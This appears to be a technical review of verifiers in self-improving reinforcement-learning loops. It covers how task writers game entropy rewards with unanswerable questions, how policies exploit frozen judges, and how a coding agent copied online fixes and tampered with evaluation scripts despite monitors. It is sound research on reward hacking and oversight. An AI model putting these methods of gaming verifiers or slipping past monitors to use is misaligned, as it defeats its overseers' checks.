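Suppose the policy makes eight attempts at the question "How long is the film that won Best Picture at the ceremony of March 1994?" and two are right. A reliable GRM accepts only those two, so p is 0.25 and the task writer earns 0.81 bits. Now suppose the question is "Which film did the winning director watch most often in 1993?" Wikipedia has no answer, so the policy guesses, and the GRM accepts four of the eight guesses more or less by chance. That makes p 0.5, and the task writer earns 1 bit, the highest possible reward.

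Random verdicts don't always split four to four. Over many groups of eight fair coin tosses, the entropy averages about 0.90 bits. With a perfect verifier, a question that the policy gets right a quarter of the time averages about 0.71 bits. So the unanswerable question still gets a higher average reward, though by less than the two single cases suggest.

A good question can earn the task writer just as much reward if the policy answers it correctly half the time, but that reward shrinks as the policy learns. Once the policy gets seven of eight right, the reward is down to 0.54 bits. Questions with random verdicts give the policy nothing to learn, so their reward stays steady and the task writer doesn't have to match them to the policy's current ability.

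The task writer's reward depends on the GRM being inconsistent. A GRM that rejected every unsupported answer, as it did with the Popeye claim, would give eight rejections and an entropy of zero, and one that accepted every answer would also give zero. This differs from the exploits in the previous section, where policies used errors that reliably favoured a particular kind of bad answer. In Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, random errors mostly slowed learning, because a policy cannot target them. But a task writer whose reward rises when verdicts disagree can target tasks on which the GRM errs at random.

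ASL has two mechanisms that might have stopped this. The first is the filter in step 1, but it relies on the same GRM. If the GRM gives eight random verdicts on a nonsensical pair and the threshold is one half, the pair needs at least five positive verdicts to pass, which happens 36% of the time. A threshold of three quarters would cut this to 3.5%. Even a strict filter could let through a question like the one about baharat, because the GRM may readily accept "mace" from the task writer and then give mixed verdicts on the policy's answers.

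The second mechanism is the request for easier questions. When its eight verdicts on a question are random, the GRM accepts four or fewer times in 64% of cases, so most such questions would lead to a request for an easier variant. But the task writer's reward depends only on entropy, so it is neither rewarded for following the request nor penalized for ignoring it.

When the GRM accepts four of eight guesses at random, a group-relative update reinforces those four and discourages the other four at full strength. Under saturation, by contrast, the rewards are identical and the policy gets no training signal. Over many questions the random updates roughly cancel out, and they take up training that could have gone to questions with answers.

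Judging each answer more than once could make the entropy reward harder to exploit. If the GRM gave four verdicts on each of the eight attempts, the four on any one attempt at the film question should agree, and the disagreement would be between attempts. On the unanswerable question, the verdicts on a single attempt would disagree with one another. A reward that counted only disagreement between attempts would therefore favour the film question. Sun and colleagues did not try this. It would multiply the compute needed for judging, and it would not help if the GRM were consistently wrong.

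The paper's explanation of the failure is plausible and fits the curves, but the evidence for its central step is indirect. The paper does not report how many third-cycle questions lacked an answer, or how often the GRM gave inconsistent verdicts on them. A question that the policy answers correctly half the time also produces high entropy, and test accuracy can level off for other reasons, as it did later even with a trained GRM. Having people check a few hundred questions, or having the GRM judge the same answers repeatedly, would distinguish between these explanations.

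Such a check works best with labels that play no part in training. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) has a model judge its own answers to mathematics problems without a reference, and reserves the true answers for auditing the judge, keeping them out of every prompt and reward.

### What training the verifier changed

Sun and colleagues then compared three versions of the loop. In the first, the GRM had no training of its own. In the second, it trained on the examples stored in step 2. That training greatly reduced the early reward hacking and let the policy improve for longer, but the policy's accuracy levelled off after several cycles too.

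In the third cycle, the third version added real verification data equal in size to 1% of Search-R1's training set. Each example paired a human-written question with either its true answer, labelled correct, or a wrong answer written by GPT-4o-mini, labelled wrong. The policy's test accuracy then rose above the level it had reached with self-generated data alone.

Sun and colleagues conclude from this that the GRM's ability limits how well the whole system can perform. They recommend training the GRM on self-generated data for most of the run and adding a small amount of real data near the end.

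In ASL, all roles share the same weights, so training the GRM also trains the policy. To judge an answer, the GRM has to search Wikipedia, read passages and compare them with a claim, which are skills the policy also needs. Sun and colleagues expect improvement in one role to carry over to the others. With GRM training, the model therefore got an extra round of practice in every cycle, and some of the gain may come from that practice rather than from better rewards.

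The real data likewise gave the GRM reliable labels but also trained the shared weights on well-written human questions, which resemble the test questions more than the task writer's do. One control would train the shared model as a policy, but not as a GRM, on the same 1% of questions. If that raised test accuracy by as much, better verification would not explain the gain. Another control would keep the GRM's weights separate, so that its training could affect the policy only through its verdicts.

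All these results come from one 7-billion-parameter model on one type of task. Sun and colleagues name the restriction to text-based search as a limitation. The paper mentions no repeated runs with different random seeds. Reinforcement-learning runs can vary a good deal, so a single set of curves is weak evidence about when the stall begins or how much real data it takes to get past it.

### Whether the verifier was frozen

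Sun and colleagues call the GRM in the failed run "frozen" in the abstract and "non-updating" in the discussion, but elsewhere they write that it was not "explicitly" trained. Because all roles share parameters, training the other roles could still have changed a GRM that was not explicitly trained, so these descriptions could refer to two different experiments.

In one, a saved copy of an earlier model gave the verdicts and stayed the same while the task writer and the policy trained. That would be a frozen verifier in the sense used in this report. In the other, the verdicts came from the current model, which skipped the GRM's training phase but still changed every time the task writer or the policy trained.

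The second reading fits the method section and the word "explicitly" better. Sun and colleagues released their code, so checking where the training program loads the GRM's weights should show which reading is correct.

If the GRM was a saved copy, the failed run is direct evidence that a frozen verifier can stall a self-improving agent. The successful run then differed in two ways, because its GRM was trained as a judge and also benefited from the policy's training. If the GRM shared the policy's current weights, the failed run suggests that a verifier not trained as a judge can fail even while it improves along with the policy. In that case, the run does not test a frozen verifier.

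On the second reading, the failed run used the same kind of GRM that had done best in the preliminary experiment, and mainly added a task writer that learned from the verdicts. This would shift some of the blame from the lack of GRM training to the entropy reward. On this reading, training the shared weights to write hard questions may also have made the model worse at judging, a possibility that Sun and colleagues do not discuss. Such interference could partly explain the sharp drops in reward at each switch between roles, which they attribute to stronger opponents.

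Calling a judge "frozen" can also mislead when its weights are fixed but its instructions change. *Hybrid Open-Ended Tri-Evolution Makes Better Deep Researcher* (Piao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose judge "evolves" along with its task writer and its policy, although the judge's weights never change. At every step, the judge reads a group of research reports and revises its own list of criteria before scoring them, adding negative criteria for undesirable behaviour such as reward hacking.

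### Where the verifier's labels came from

Training the GRM helps only if the labels it learns from are reliable. According to the method section, the labels in ASL are the GRM's own verdicts from step 2. Yet Sun and colleagues write that GRM training relies on "rule-based verification" and makes the GRM more faithful to verifiable correctness.

These statements are easiest to reconcile if the rule only checks whether the new verdict equals the stored one. The GRM would then receive no outside information about correctness and would learn to reproduce its own verdicts. Alternatively, the program may label each verdict by comparing the policy's answer with the task writer's reference answer. The GRM would then learn from what the task writer found when it searched, which could be useful, although the reference answers would sometimes be wrong or incomplete. The released code should also show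 which interpretation is correct.

Training a GRM on its own verdicts may still reduce reward hacking, because it makes the verdicts more consistent. Suppose the GRM accepts a certain kind of unsupported answer 70% of the time, so that about 70% of the stored labels for such answers are "correct". If it keeps accepting 70% of them, it matches the stored label 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), whereas always answering "correct" would match 70% of the time. Rewarding matches therefore pushes the GRM towards giving the same verdict every time. Once it gives the same verdict on all eight answers to a question, the entropy is zero and the task writer gets no reward for that question.

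So the exploit could disappear without the GRM learning anything about which answers are right. In this example, the GRM would even become more likely to accept unsupported claims, which the policy could then exploit. Self-labelling of this kind would also fit the observed results, in which progress lasted longer before reaching a new plateau and real labels then brought a further gain, though other explanations fit too.

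The GRM's rising accuracy on questions with known answers doesn't rule this out, because consistency alone can raise accuracy. If the GRM learns to always give its usual verdict on each question, it becomes right every time on a question it used to get right in 70% of attempts, but wrong every time on questions it usually got wrong. A 7-billion-parameter model that can search Wikipedia is probably right more often than not on ordinary factual questions, so greater consistency could raise its average accuracy a good deal before the gains ran out.

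### A search agent that improved with a fixed verifier

In *SearchMaster*, Tan, Cao and colleagues (2026) also trained a search agent on questions that it wrote for itself, with one set of weights for the task writer and the policy. Their verifier was a copy of the initial model whose weights stayed frozen throughout training.

The agent nevertheless kept its gains over 20 iterations. The version based on Qwen3.5-9B rose from 30.12% to 60.24% on BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of difficult browsing questions, and a version based on a 27-billion-parameter model rose from 54.46% to 72.29%. GPT-5 graded the final answers against the correct ones, so the agent could not have reached these scores merely by satisfying its training verifier.

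The complete system rewards questions that require many searches. Tan and colleagues also tested a simpler version whose task writer was rewarded most when the policy succeeded half the time, much as in ASL. Its difficulty reward was 1 − |2C/K − 1| for C successes in K attempts. Two successes in eight give 0.5 and four give 1, so the incentive to seek random verdicts would have been even stronger than under ASL's entropy reward. This version still reached 45.18%.

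The most important difference is probably that the verifier saw a reference answer, recorded by the task writer, and only had to compare the policy's answer with it. If a question has no real answer, eight guesses will rarely match the reference, and the verifier rejects them all. The question then looks impossibly hard and earns a difficulty reward of zero, whereas in ASL it looked ideally difficult.

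The verifier also screened the questions before they reached the policy. It checked whether the evidence gathered by the task writer supported the reference answer, and it removed questions that it could answer without searching. Tan and colleagues later had a different model, GLM-5, classify 10,000 questions from each of several versions of the task writer. Questions counted as invalid if they gave away the answer or lacked support in the evidence. With the full system's prompt, the share of invalid questions fell from 15.8% before training to 6.4% after, the opposite of the trend that Sun and colleagues describe.

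As the policy improved, the simpler version's task writer drifted towards questions that needed only two or three searches. A reward for search depth kept the number between eight and ten. Without that reward, a shallow question that the policy gets right half the time scores as high as a deep one.

*SearchMaster* shows that a search agent can improve substantially with a frozen verifier, at least when the verifier has a reference answer and the system screens its questions. This does not refute the result from ASL, because the setups differed. *SearchMaster* used a newer model and trained both roles at the same time, and its 20 iterations covered only 1,280 starting documents. ASL trained each role against fixed opponents until it had collected enough questions or stopped improving, which gave the task writer longer to find a weakness.

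### Which verifier errors a task writer can use

A system's rule for rewarding its task writer determines which of the verifier's mistakes the task writer gains from provoking. The table applies three such rules to a question with eight attempts. The last is *J-Zero*'s rule, except that it omits the penalty for repetition and uses a yes-or-no verdict instead of a numerical score.

| Reward rule | 0 accepted | 2 accepted | 4 accepted | 8 accepted |
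|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy (ASL) | 0 | 0.81 | 1 | 0 |
| Closeness to half (simpler *SearchMaster*) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| One minus the average (*J-Zero*) | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 |

The first two rules reward the task writer when verdicts vary at random, and the third rewards it when the judge wrongly rejects everything. A verifier that is safe with one rule may be exploitable with another, even if its error rates stay the same.

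Later systems have kept the preference for medium difficulty. *ARISE-RL* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) cites ASL as an earlier self-improving method and applies the idea to open-ended research and travel planning. Its task writer also earns the most when half of the attempts succeed, but it earns nothing unless it has obtained at least one real result from a tool before writing criteria that depend on that tool. This discourages invented requirements, but one real search result does not guarantee that a question has an answer. According to Tan and colleagues, *Dr. Zero* also bases the task writer's reward on the policy's success rate. In that paper, a 3-billion-parameter search agent matched a fully supervised one overall, so a preference for medium difficulty does not by itself prevent progress.

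*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) makes the more pessimistic argument that any sufficiently capable task writer has several dominant strategies that leave the policy with nothing useful to learn. In Go or chess, the rules limit what either player can do, and extensive self-play can be expected to explore those possibilities. A task writer, however, chooses the problem itself. A better verifier would remove the reward for random verdicts, but not necessarily the task writer's dominant strategies. As mitigations, the paper suggests tying tasks closely to real material and limiting the amount of self-play.

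## Retraining the verifier with evidence from outside it

The self-improving search agent got past its plateau when its verifier trained on a small amount of real data. Other researchers have used outside evidence, such as an answer key, a set of tests or a log of the agent's actions, in every update of the verifier. Several also ran the same system with the verifier frozen.

### A reward model corrected by a rule

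*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm that updates both the policy and the reward model in every training step. The tasks are mathematics problems with known answers. The reward model, VerifyRM, is a discriminative model with 1.5 billion parameters that reads the problem, the known answer and the policy's full response.

The algorithm relies on an asymmetry in Math-Verify, a program that extracts the final answer from a response and compares it with the known one. On a benchmark of labelled responses, Math-Verify accepted 360, of which 345 were right, a precision of 96%. But the benchmark contained 549 right responses, so the program found only 63% of them (its recall). It tends to miss answers in unusual formats. Hong and colleagues therefore trust its acceptances and use the reward model to score the policy's responses. Each training step has four parts:

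1. Policy update: the policy writes 16 responses to each problem, VerifyRM scores them, and group-relative policy optimization updates the policy.
2. Positive example: the training program picks one response at random from those that Math-Verify accepts.
3. Negative example: an assistant language model rewrites this response so that it ends in a wrong answer. If Math-Verify accepts the rewrite, the assistant tries again.
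4. Reward-model update: VerifyRM's weights change so that the positive example scores higher than the negative one.

The last part minimises a contrastive loss, which depends only on the difference between the two scores:

loss = −log σ(R₊ − R₋), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

R₊ and R₋ are the scores of the right and wrong responses before VerifyRM converts them to the range from 0 to 1. If the right response scores 1 and the wrong one scores 2, the difference is −1, σ(−1) is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. If they score 4 and 1, the difference is 3 and the loss is only 0.05. The gradient of the loss with respect to the difference is about 15 times as large for the first pair, so training concentrates on pairs that the model ranks wrongly.

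The updates never use the policy's wrong responses that VerifyRM accepted as negative examples. They may still weaken an exploit, because the two responses in a pair share most of their text. If the policy has begun to end every response with a phrase that raises its score, the phrase will often appear in both, and VerifyRM will have to tell the responses apart by their answers. This explanation is untested. If the policy no longer produced any right answers, it would supply no positive examples, and the reward model would stop learning.

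The check on negative examples is weaker than the check on positive ones. Of the 738 benchmark responses that Math-Verify rejected, 204 were correct. The share of mislabelled negatives in training is probably much lower, because the assistant is told to give a wrong answer. But the assistant is a copy of the small initial policy, so it may not always follow that instruction.

Hong and colleagues trained two small policies with three kinds of reward and tested them on five mathematics benchmarks:

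| Reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B, average accuracy | Llama-3.2-1B, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 54.57% | 38.50% |
| Math-Verify | 57.48% | 42.19% |
| Frozen VerifyRM | 29.17% | 24.80% |
| Cooper | 58.02% | 42.69% |

The paper reports an average of 38.91% for Qwen with the frozen verifier, but the five individual scores average 29.17%. For the initial Qwen policy, it reports 54.93%, while the scores average 54.57%. Qwen's average therefore fell by 25.4 percentage points, rather than the 16.0 implied by the reported averages.

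With the frozen verifier, the training reward jumped to nearly 1.0 around step 120 while accuracy on MATH500, one of the five benchmarks, collapsed. With Cooper, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy kept rising. According to the paper's text, accuracy in the frozen run fell from 58% to below 52%, but the results table lists it as 29.70%. The two figures may come from different points in the run.

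The run with the frozen verifier reached 58% on MATH500 before it collapsed, and Cooper, which retrained its verifier, finished at 58.05%. On this benchmark, retraining prevented a collapse but did not raise peak accuracy. A team that stopped the frozen run before the collapse would have lost little accuracy, but it would have needed labelled test problems to know when to stop.

VerifyRM's accuracy on the fixed benchmark stayed at about 89.7% throughout co-training. Whatever protected the policy did not show up there.

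The gain over Math-Verify alone was about half a point for both policies. Hong and colleagues averaged eight samples per problem, which reduces noise in the evaluation but not variation between training runs. When they rounded Cooper's scores to 0 or 1, the gain for Qwen shrank to 0.38 points. The experiment therefore gives strong evidence that updating this reward model was better than freezing it, but weak evidence that a developer with known answers and a good rule for checking against them needs a reward model.

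The frozen VerifyRM also failed, even though it was given the known answer. Access to the answer had seemed to protect the frozen judge in *SearchMaster*, which was a much larger generative model. VerifyRM is a small classifier that scores a whole worked solution, which probably gives the policy more ways to influence the score.

### A generative verifier trained on known answers

*RL Tango* (2025) applies co-training to a generative verifier. The 7-billion-parameter verifier receives a problem and the policy's step-by-step solution, but not the known answer. It writes a judgement of each step, then a verdict on the whole solution.

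The policy gets a reward of 1 from a rule if its final answer matches the known one, and the verifier adds or subtracts 1/K for each of the K steps. The verifier earns a reward when its overall verdict agrees with the rule, so nobody has to label the steps. The policy takes three training steps for every one the verifier takes. Over the run, the weight of the verifier's judgements falls from 0.1 to 0.001, partly to reduce the risk of reward hacking late in training.

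After 200 steps, Tango's policy averaged 46.1% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 37.0% for a policy trained with the rule alone. Some of the individual gains come from only a few problems. AIME 2025 has 30, so an increase from 10% to 20% means three more correct answers. PRIME, an earlier method, also updates its verifier on known answers, but its verifier is discriminative. In a separate comparison, PRIME averaged 44.8% and a longer run of Tango averaged 49.5%. Updating the verifier cannot by itself explain that difference, because both methods do it.

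The comparison with a frozen verifier comes from a smaller experiment with two 1.5-billion-parameter models, in which the policy had to join the last letters of the words in a list. With a frozen verifier, the policy's accuracy did not improve for the first 20 steps. It began to rise only as the verifier's judgements were given less weight, and it ended below that of a policy trained with the rule alone. Joint training gave the best result.

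This frozen generative verifier was worse than no verifier. But its feedback was poor from the first step, before the policy had changed much, so the experiment shows the harm an inaccurate judge can do rather than the effect of a good judge becoming outdated.

In another condition, *RL Tango* kept the policy fixed and trained only the verifier, whose accuracy improved and then levelled off. Freezing this better verifier and training a new policy with it would have helped to distinguish the two explanations, but the paper reports only the verifier's accuracy for this condition.

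### Critics that direct an outside check

In *RLAC* (2025), a learned critic chooses what to check, and an outside check determines every reward. A policy writes a short biography. The critic, another language model, picks one claim that is likely to be wrong, and a validator compares that claim with Wikipedia. If the claim is wrong, the critic earns 1 and the policy earns 0. The rewards are reversed if the claim is right.

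Freezing the critic therefore keeps the outside check and changes only what that check covers. The table gives the average number of facts in eight-sentence biographies written by a 4-billion-parameter policy.

| Training | Right facts | Wrong facts | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.62 | 12.08 | 0.619 |
| Validator replaced by random labels | 19.84 | 12.83 | 0.607 |
| Frozen critic | 17.77 | 3.77 | 0.825 |
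| Co-trained critic | 21.58 | 4.84 | 0.817 |

Training against the frozen critic produced the higher share of correct facts, but the policy achieved this by writing less. Its biographies contained fewer correct facts than before training, while training with the co-trained critic led to more. Whether this counts as reward hacking depends on the purpose. The frozen critic was slightly better for a reader who wants as few errors as possible, but worse for one who wants an informative biography.

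Late in training, about 19% of the facts that the frozen critic flagged were wrong, compared with about 40% for the co-trained critic. If the training biographies had the same mix of right and wrong facts as the test biographies, a critic that picked facts at random would have flagged a wrong one about 18% of the time, so the frozen critic had become little better than chance.

The result was similar on programming tasks, where the critic proposes a test case that the policy's program might fail. Over three rounds, the share of tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% for the frozen critic but stayed above 39% for the co-trained one. The effect on the policy was small. On HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short programming tasks, the policies trained with the two critics scored 92.1% and 93.3%, a difference of two tasks.

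*RLAC* also suggests that training a critic can be useful even when a reliable outside check exists, because the critic can reduce the number of calls to that check. Checking every fact in the biographies written by a larger, 8-billion-parameter policy took 438,949 calls to the validator and resulted in a correct-fact share of 0.867. Having a critic choose which facts to check took 76,800 calls and resulted in a share of 0.889. This benefit does not apply to Cooper, because Math-Verify can check every answer with little compute.

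*No More Stale Feedback* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested a critic that advises an agent instead of scoring it. The agents worked in four environments, including a simulated online shop, a household and a science laboratory. The environment scores each attempt. The critic uses the attempt and its score to write advice, and the agent tries again. The critic gets a larger reward the more the score improves.

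When a 4-billion-parameter model served as both agent and critic, freezing the critic lowered the agent's average score from 77.9 to 69.5. In the household and laboratory environments, the agent did worse than one trained with no critic. In the shop environment, the frozen critic helped early on, but the agent's progress then slowed, and the agent trained with an updated critic overtook it. We would expect this pattern if the critic's advice became outdated as the agent improved, so it supports updating the critic better than the word puzzle result does. Li and colleagues also sorted the agent's failures by cause at three stages of training, and the most common causes changed in all four environments.

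### Collapses that true labels did not prevent

A verifier given outside labels may still fail to learn from them. *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains one model both to write programs and to judge them. For each problem, the model uses four rollouts to write programs and four to judge pairs of them. Tests determine which programs are correct, and the results provide both the solver's rewards and the verifier's labels.

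The verifier gives each program in a pair a score v between 0 and 1. The label y is 1 for a program that passes the tests and 0 for one that fails. Each program contributes 1 − |v − y| if v is within 0.2 of y, and 0 otherwise. The verifier's reward is the average of the two contributions. For example, if the verifier gives a passing program 0.9 and a failing one 0.3, its reward is (0.9 + 0) / 2 = 0.45.

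The threshold of 0.2 prevents what Singh and colleagues call the safe-bet collapse. Without it, the verifier learned to give every program a middling score such as 0.5, which always earns a reward of 0.5 but doesn't indicate whether the program is right. When a verifier cannot yet tell right from wrong and assigns a program an even chance of being right, every score has an expected reward of 0.5, so it has no incentive to choose a score near 0 or 1. With the threshold, a score of 0.5 earns nothing, while a score of 0 or 1 still earns 0.5 on average.

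In the second collapse, the solver could drift towards writing empty or obviously wrong programs when the training pairs included two wrong programs, because the verifier could easily reject such programs and earn a high reward. The solver earns no reward from the tests for an empty program, so the drift presumably comes from the weights that the two roles share. Singh and colleagues prevent this by using only pairs with at least one correct program. The failure resembles that of the self-improving search agent, where the verifier's weakness shaped the questions that the task writer produced.

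A third collapse occurred in *RL Tango*. Most of the policy's early solutions were wrong, and the verifier soon learned to label every solution incorrect. To correct this, *RL Tango* weighted each example in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples in its class. With 90 wrong solutions and 10 right ones, each right solution then counts three times as much as each wrong one. The wrong solutions still have three times as much total influence as the right ones, down from nine times without the weighting.

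In all three cases the labels came from tests or known answers, but in two of them the verifier learned to give the same response every time because doing so earned enough reward. A team that retrains its verifier therefore needs to track separately how often it accepts right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones, because average reward or accuracy can hide this failure.

*V1* suggests that learning to judge solutions helps a model solve problems. On three programming benchmarks, a model trained jointly to solve and judge solved between 2.7 and 8.7 percentage points more problems at the first attempt than a model that used all eight rollouts for solving. The paper does not examine whether a policy exploits its verifier, because the solver's reward comes from tests.

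### A monitor for coding agents

Tests check the final state of a program, not how the agent produced it. *The Verification Horizon* describes software tasks in which an agent fixes a bug from a real public project and earns a reward if the tests pass. The original fix is often online, so the agent can look it up and copy it.

To close the obvious leaks, the Qwen Team first removed later changes from each project's history and cut off network access where a task did not need it. It then reviewed the agent's behaviour on the training tasks. The agent retrieved some form of the solution in 4.3% of rollouts, and these passed 72.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% for all rollouts. It tampered with the evaluation scripts in 8.3% of rollouts, but these passed only 41.5% of the time. These are correlations, and the agent may tamper more often when a task is hard, but they suggest that training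 would reinforce copying solutions more than tampering.

To discourage such shortcuts, the team added a monitor that checks the log of each rollout against a list of suspicious patterns, such as opening a page that contains the original repair. The log contains the agent's commands, network requests, opened files and final changes. A match triggers a penalty during training.

After each training interval, the team samples rollouts from the current policy, prioritising those that passed the tests or triggered the monitor. A reviewing agent searches them for new shortcuts, and the team adds recurring ones to the list. The verifier consists of fixed tests and a monitor whose instructions change. Its outside evidence is the record of the agent's behaviour, and it receives no new labels of correct and incorrect repairs.

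The table gives averages over three benchmarks of software repair. The last row is the sum of the other two.

| Result | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests, no suspicious pattern ("clean") | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed the tests, suspicious pattern ("hacked") | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed the tests | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The policy trained without the monitor scores almost eight points higher on the tests, but over 40% of its successes involved a flagged shortcut. During that run, the pass rate could stay high even as the clean rate fell sharply late in training, which meets the definition of reward hacking.

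But a success counts as clean whenever the monitor doesn't flag it, and one of the two policies was trained to avoid being flagged. That policy could look better than it is if it uses shortcuts missing from the monitor's list. The unmonitored policy could look worse than it is, because an agent that opened the original repair but then found its own solution still counts as hacked. A simple check would be to run both policies without network access or project history, so that neither could copy the repair, and compare their ordinary pass rates.

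The experiment also compares an updated monitor with no monitor, so it does not measure the value of updating. A monitor that kept its first list of patterns might have done nearly as well, or the policy might have switched to shortcuts outside that list. Counting the hacks that only the later patterns caught would help decide between these possibilities. The result is still good evidence for watching how an agent reaches its answer.

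*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) extends the same approach to learned reward models. A separate language model periodically reads rollouts and their scores, looks for undesirable behaviour that the reward model seems to reward, and writes penalties for it. The reward model still supplies the main score.

### Separating updates from new information

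In each comparison with a frozen verifier or critic, the updated one changed along with the policy and also received information about correctness that the frozen one never got. This extra information can be substantial. In Cooper, VerifyRM had trained on 58,700 labelled responses before the policy's training began, and the updated version could then receive up to 100,000 more pairs during ten passes through 10,000 problems. The frozen version might have held up much better if it had trained on those pairs first.

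The same problem affects the other studies. The frozen verifier in *RL Tango*'s word puzzle was not trained on the rewards from known answers that improved the trained one. The frozen critics of *RLAC* and Li and colleagues learned nothing from the validator or the environment. *RLAC*'s run with random labels shows that updates are useless if the labels carry no information, but those labels also determined the policy's reward, so the run cannot isolate their effect on the critic.

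Some experiments change more than whether the verifier is updated. *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests* (2026) co-trains a programmer and a verifier with known results. Removing the verifier's role lowered the average score from 35.94 to 33.51. This measures the value of having a verifier in training, so it doesn't show whether the verifier needs updating.

The missing control is a frozen verifier that receives the same labels in advance. Those labels partly concern answers that the policy has yet to write, but researchers could save them from a co-trained run and reuse them. A full comparison would have four conditions:

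| Condition | Labels the verifier receives | Verifier during policy training |
|---|---|---|
| A | Original training set only | Frozen |
| B | Original set, plus extra labels on the initial policy's answers | Frozen |
| C | Original set, plus all labels saved from an earlier run of D | Frozen |
| D | Original set, plus new labels on the current policy's answers | Updated |

B and C would get as many extra labels as D. The difference between A and B would then measure the value of more labels, and the difference between B and C the value of labels on later answers. The difference between C and D would show whether updating the verifier during training matters. Published comparisons are mostly between A and D, so they combine all three effects.

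If B did as well as D, a developer could spend the whole labelling budget before training and keep a simpler system. If C did much better than B, the verifier would need examples of the policy's later behaviour, perhaps from a trial run. If only D worked, that would be good evidence for continual retraining. Zhao and colleagues' repaired judge suggests that labels collected in advance can fix a weakness developers have already found, but it doesn't show whether they can fix weaknesses that appear only later.

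*V1* comes closest to the missing control. Singh and colleagues trained two models to write programs and judge them. The first learned to judge from its own current programs, while the second learned from programs that the initial model had written before training. Both models had labels from tests, and both kept training as judges. The first did better on every benchmark at choosing among several of its own solutions, which is evidence that labels on current answers are more useful than labels on old ones. But neither judge was frozen, and the experiment measured how well the models selected solutions, so it doesn't show whether fresh labels would prevent reward hacking.

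Even condition C would not match D perfectly, because a new policy trained on the frozen verifier might develop differently from the policy that produced the saved labels and find verifier errors that those labels do not cover. Researchers would need several runs of each condition to tell such differences from chance. For the final evaluation, they would also need correct labels that no verifier had trained on. These are easy to get for mathematics problems but much harder to get for research reports or web pages.

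## Retraining the verifier on labels the system makes itself

Moya and colleagues, whose theory describes when reward rises while correctness falls, prove that in general a verifier cannot make up for scarce outside labels by finding its own mistakes in the record of the training run, even if that record includes every question, answer, verdict and weight update. Whether a frozen verifier accepts wrong answers, which answers those are, and how to make them rarer without losing correct ones cannot be determined from its verdicts.

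### Two correctness rules with the same record

Suppose a judge without an answer key accepts both "195 minutes" and "142 minutes" as the Best Picture winner's running time. Rule A counts 195 as correct and 142 as wrong, and rule B does the reverse.

Suppose the same training program runs once under each correctness rule, with the same initial policy and the same random choices. Both runs draw the same first question, and the policy gives the same answer. The verdict depends only on the question and the answer, so the verdict and the weight update are also the same in both runs. Both runs therefore begin the second step with the same policy, and the argument repeats for every later step. The two records are identical because no step of the training loop uses the correctness rule.

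A monitor that reads only the record therefore behaves the same way under both rules. If it labels "142 minutes" as the error, it is right under rule A and wrong under rule B. For any accepted answer, some rule that fits the record makes the monitor wrong at least half the time, so it cannot guarantee accuracy above 50%.

Detecting whether any accepted answers are wrong is just as hard. The records are again the same whether the rule makes some accepted answers wrong or all of them right, so a monitor that raises the alarm in 90% of runs with accepted errors also raises it in 90% of runs without any.

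The same argument applies to attempts to steer the policy. An update that makes "142 minutes" rarer and "195 minutes" more common is ideal under rule A, but under rule B it shifts the policy from correct answers toward errors. Neither more verdicts from the same verifier nor a penalty for drifting from the initial policy helps, because the penalty depends only on the policy and the verifier.

Moya and colleagues aim to reduce the probability that an answer is both wrong and accepted, not just the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If acceptance rises from 40% to 80% while that share falls from 25% to 20%, accepted errors still rise from 10% to 16% of all answers.

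### Correcting the policy with audits

An audit shows whether an accepted answer is correct. A single audit of "142 minutes" would eliminate one of the two rules above. Moya and colleagues use audit labels to correct the policy's updates but leave the verifier frozen.

The simplest correction pushes the weights in the direction that makes the audited errors less likely. But a language model uses the same weights for all its answers, so this push can also make correct answers rarer. Moya and colleagues therefore remove the part of the push that would change acceptance:

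correction = −λ × (h − the part of h that lies along g)

Here h is the direction in which the probability of audited errors rises fastest, g is the corresponding direction for acceptance, and λ sets the strength of the correction. The remaining correction is at right angles to g, so at that moment it does not affect how fast acceptance grows. If the verifier never rejects a correct answer, the probability of acceptance is the probability of a correct answer plus the probability of an accepted error, so any probability the correction takes from accepted errors goes to correct answers.

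Take a policy with two parameters, and let g = (0.5, 0) and h = (0.2, 0.1), with audits that cover every accepted error. The rates of change are:

| Update | Accepted errors | Correct answers | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | +0.10 | +0.15 | +0.25 |
| Reward and simple correction, λ = 4 | −0.10 | −0.05 | −0.15 |
| Reward and projected correction, λ = 12 | −0.02 | +0.27 | +0.25 |

The simple correction reduces both correct and incorrect accepted answers. The projected correction keeps only (0, 0.1) of h, so it needs a larger λ, but correct answers grow faster than with the reward alone. If λ is below 10, the projected correction slows the growth of accepted errors without reversing it.

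In simulations with a small neural policy, the simple correction did at first reduce both probabilities, while the projected one reduced errors and raised correctness. The researchers also tried the projected correction on the digit-replacement task, where the policy had learned to get only the last two digits right. They audited each accepted answer with a fixed probability:

| Share of accepted answers audited | Correct answers on test prompts |
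|---|---|
| None | 2.2% |
| 25% | 95.2% |
| 100% | 97.2% |

Auditing half of the accepted answers also reduced errors and raised correctness. The improvement is very large, but the task suits the method. The policy cheated mainly by copying the hint, so each audited error was informative about nearly all the others. A program also supplied the labels, so nobody had to check answers by hand. If a judge accepted 60% of the 512 search sessions in a training pass, auditing a quarter of the accepted answers would mean checking about 77 by hand, and the next pass would need as many again.

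The formal guarantee assumes that updates are exact and that audits cover every policy error that the verifier accepts. If audits are random, each error found must be weighted to account for those missed. At an audit rate of 25%, each one counts four times, so updates point in the right direction on average but are individually noisy.

### What the theorems leave open

The impossibility results are worst-case results, because they require a method to work under every correctness rule that fits the verdicts, including absurd ones. Anyone who knows that *Schindler's List* runs 195 minutes can discard rule B without an audit, and Moya and colleagues acknowledge that such knowledge of the task can defeat their argument.

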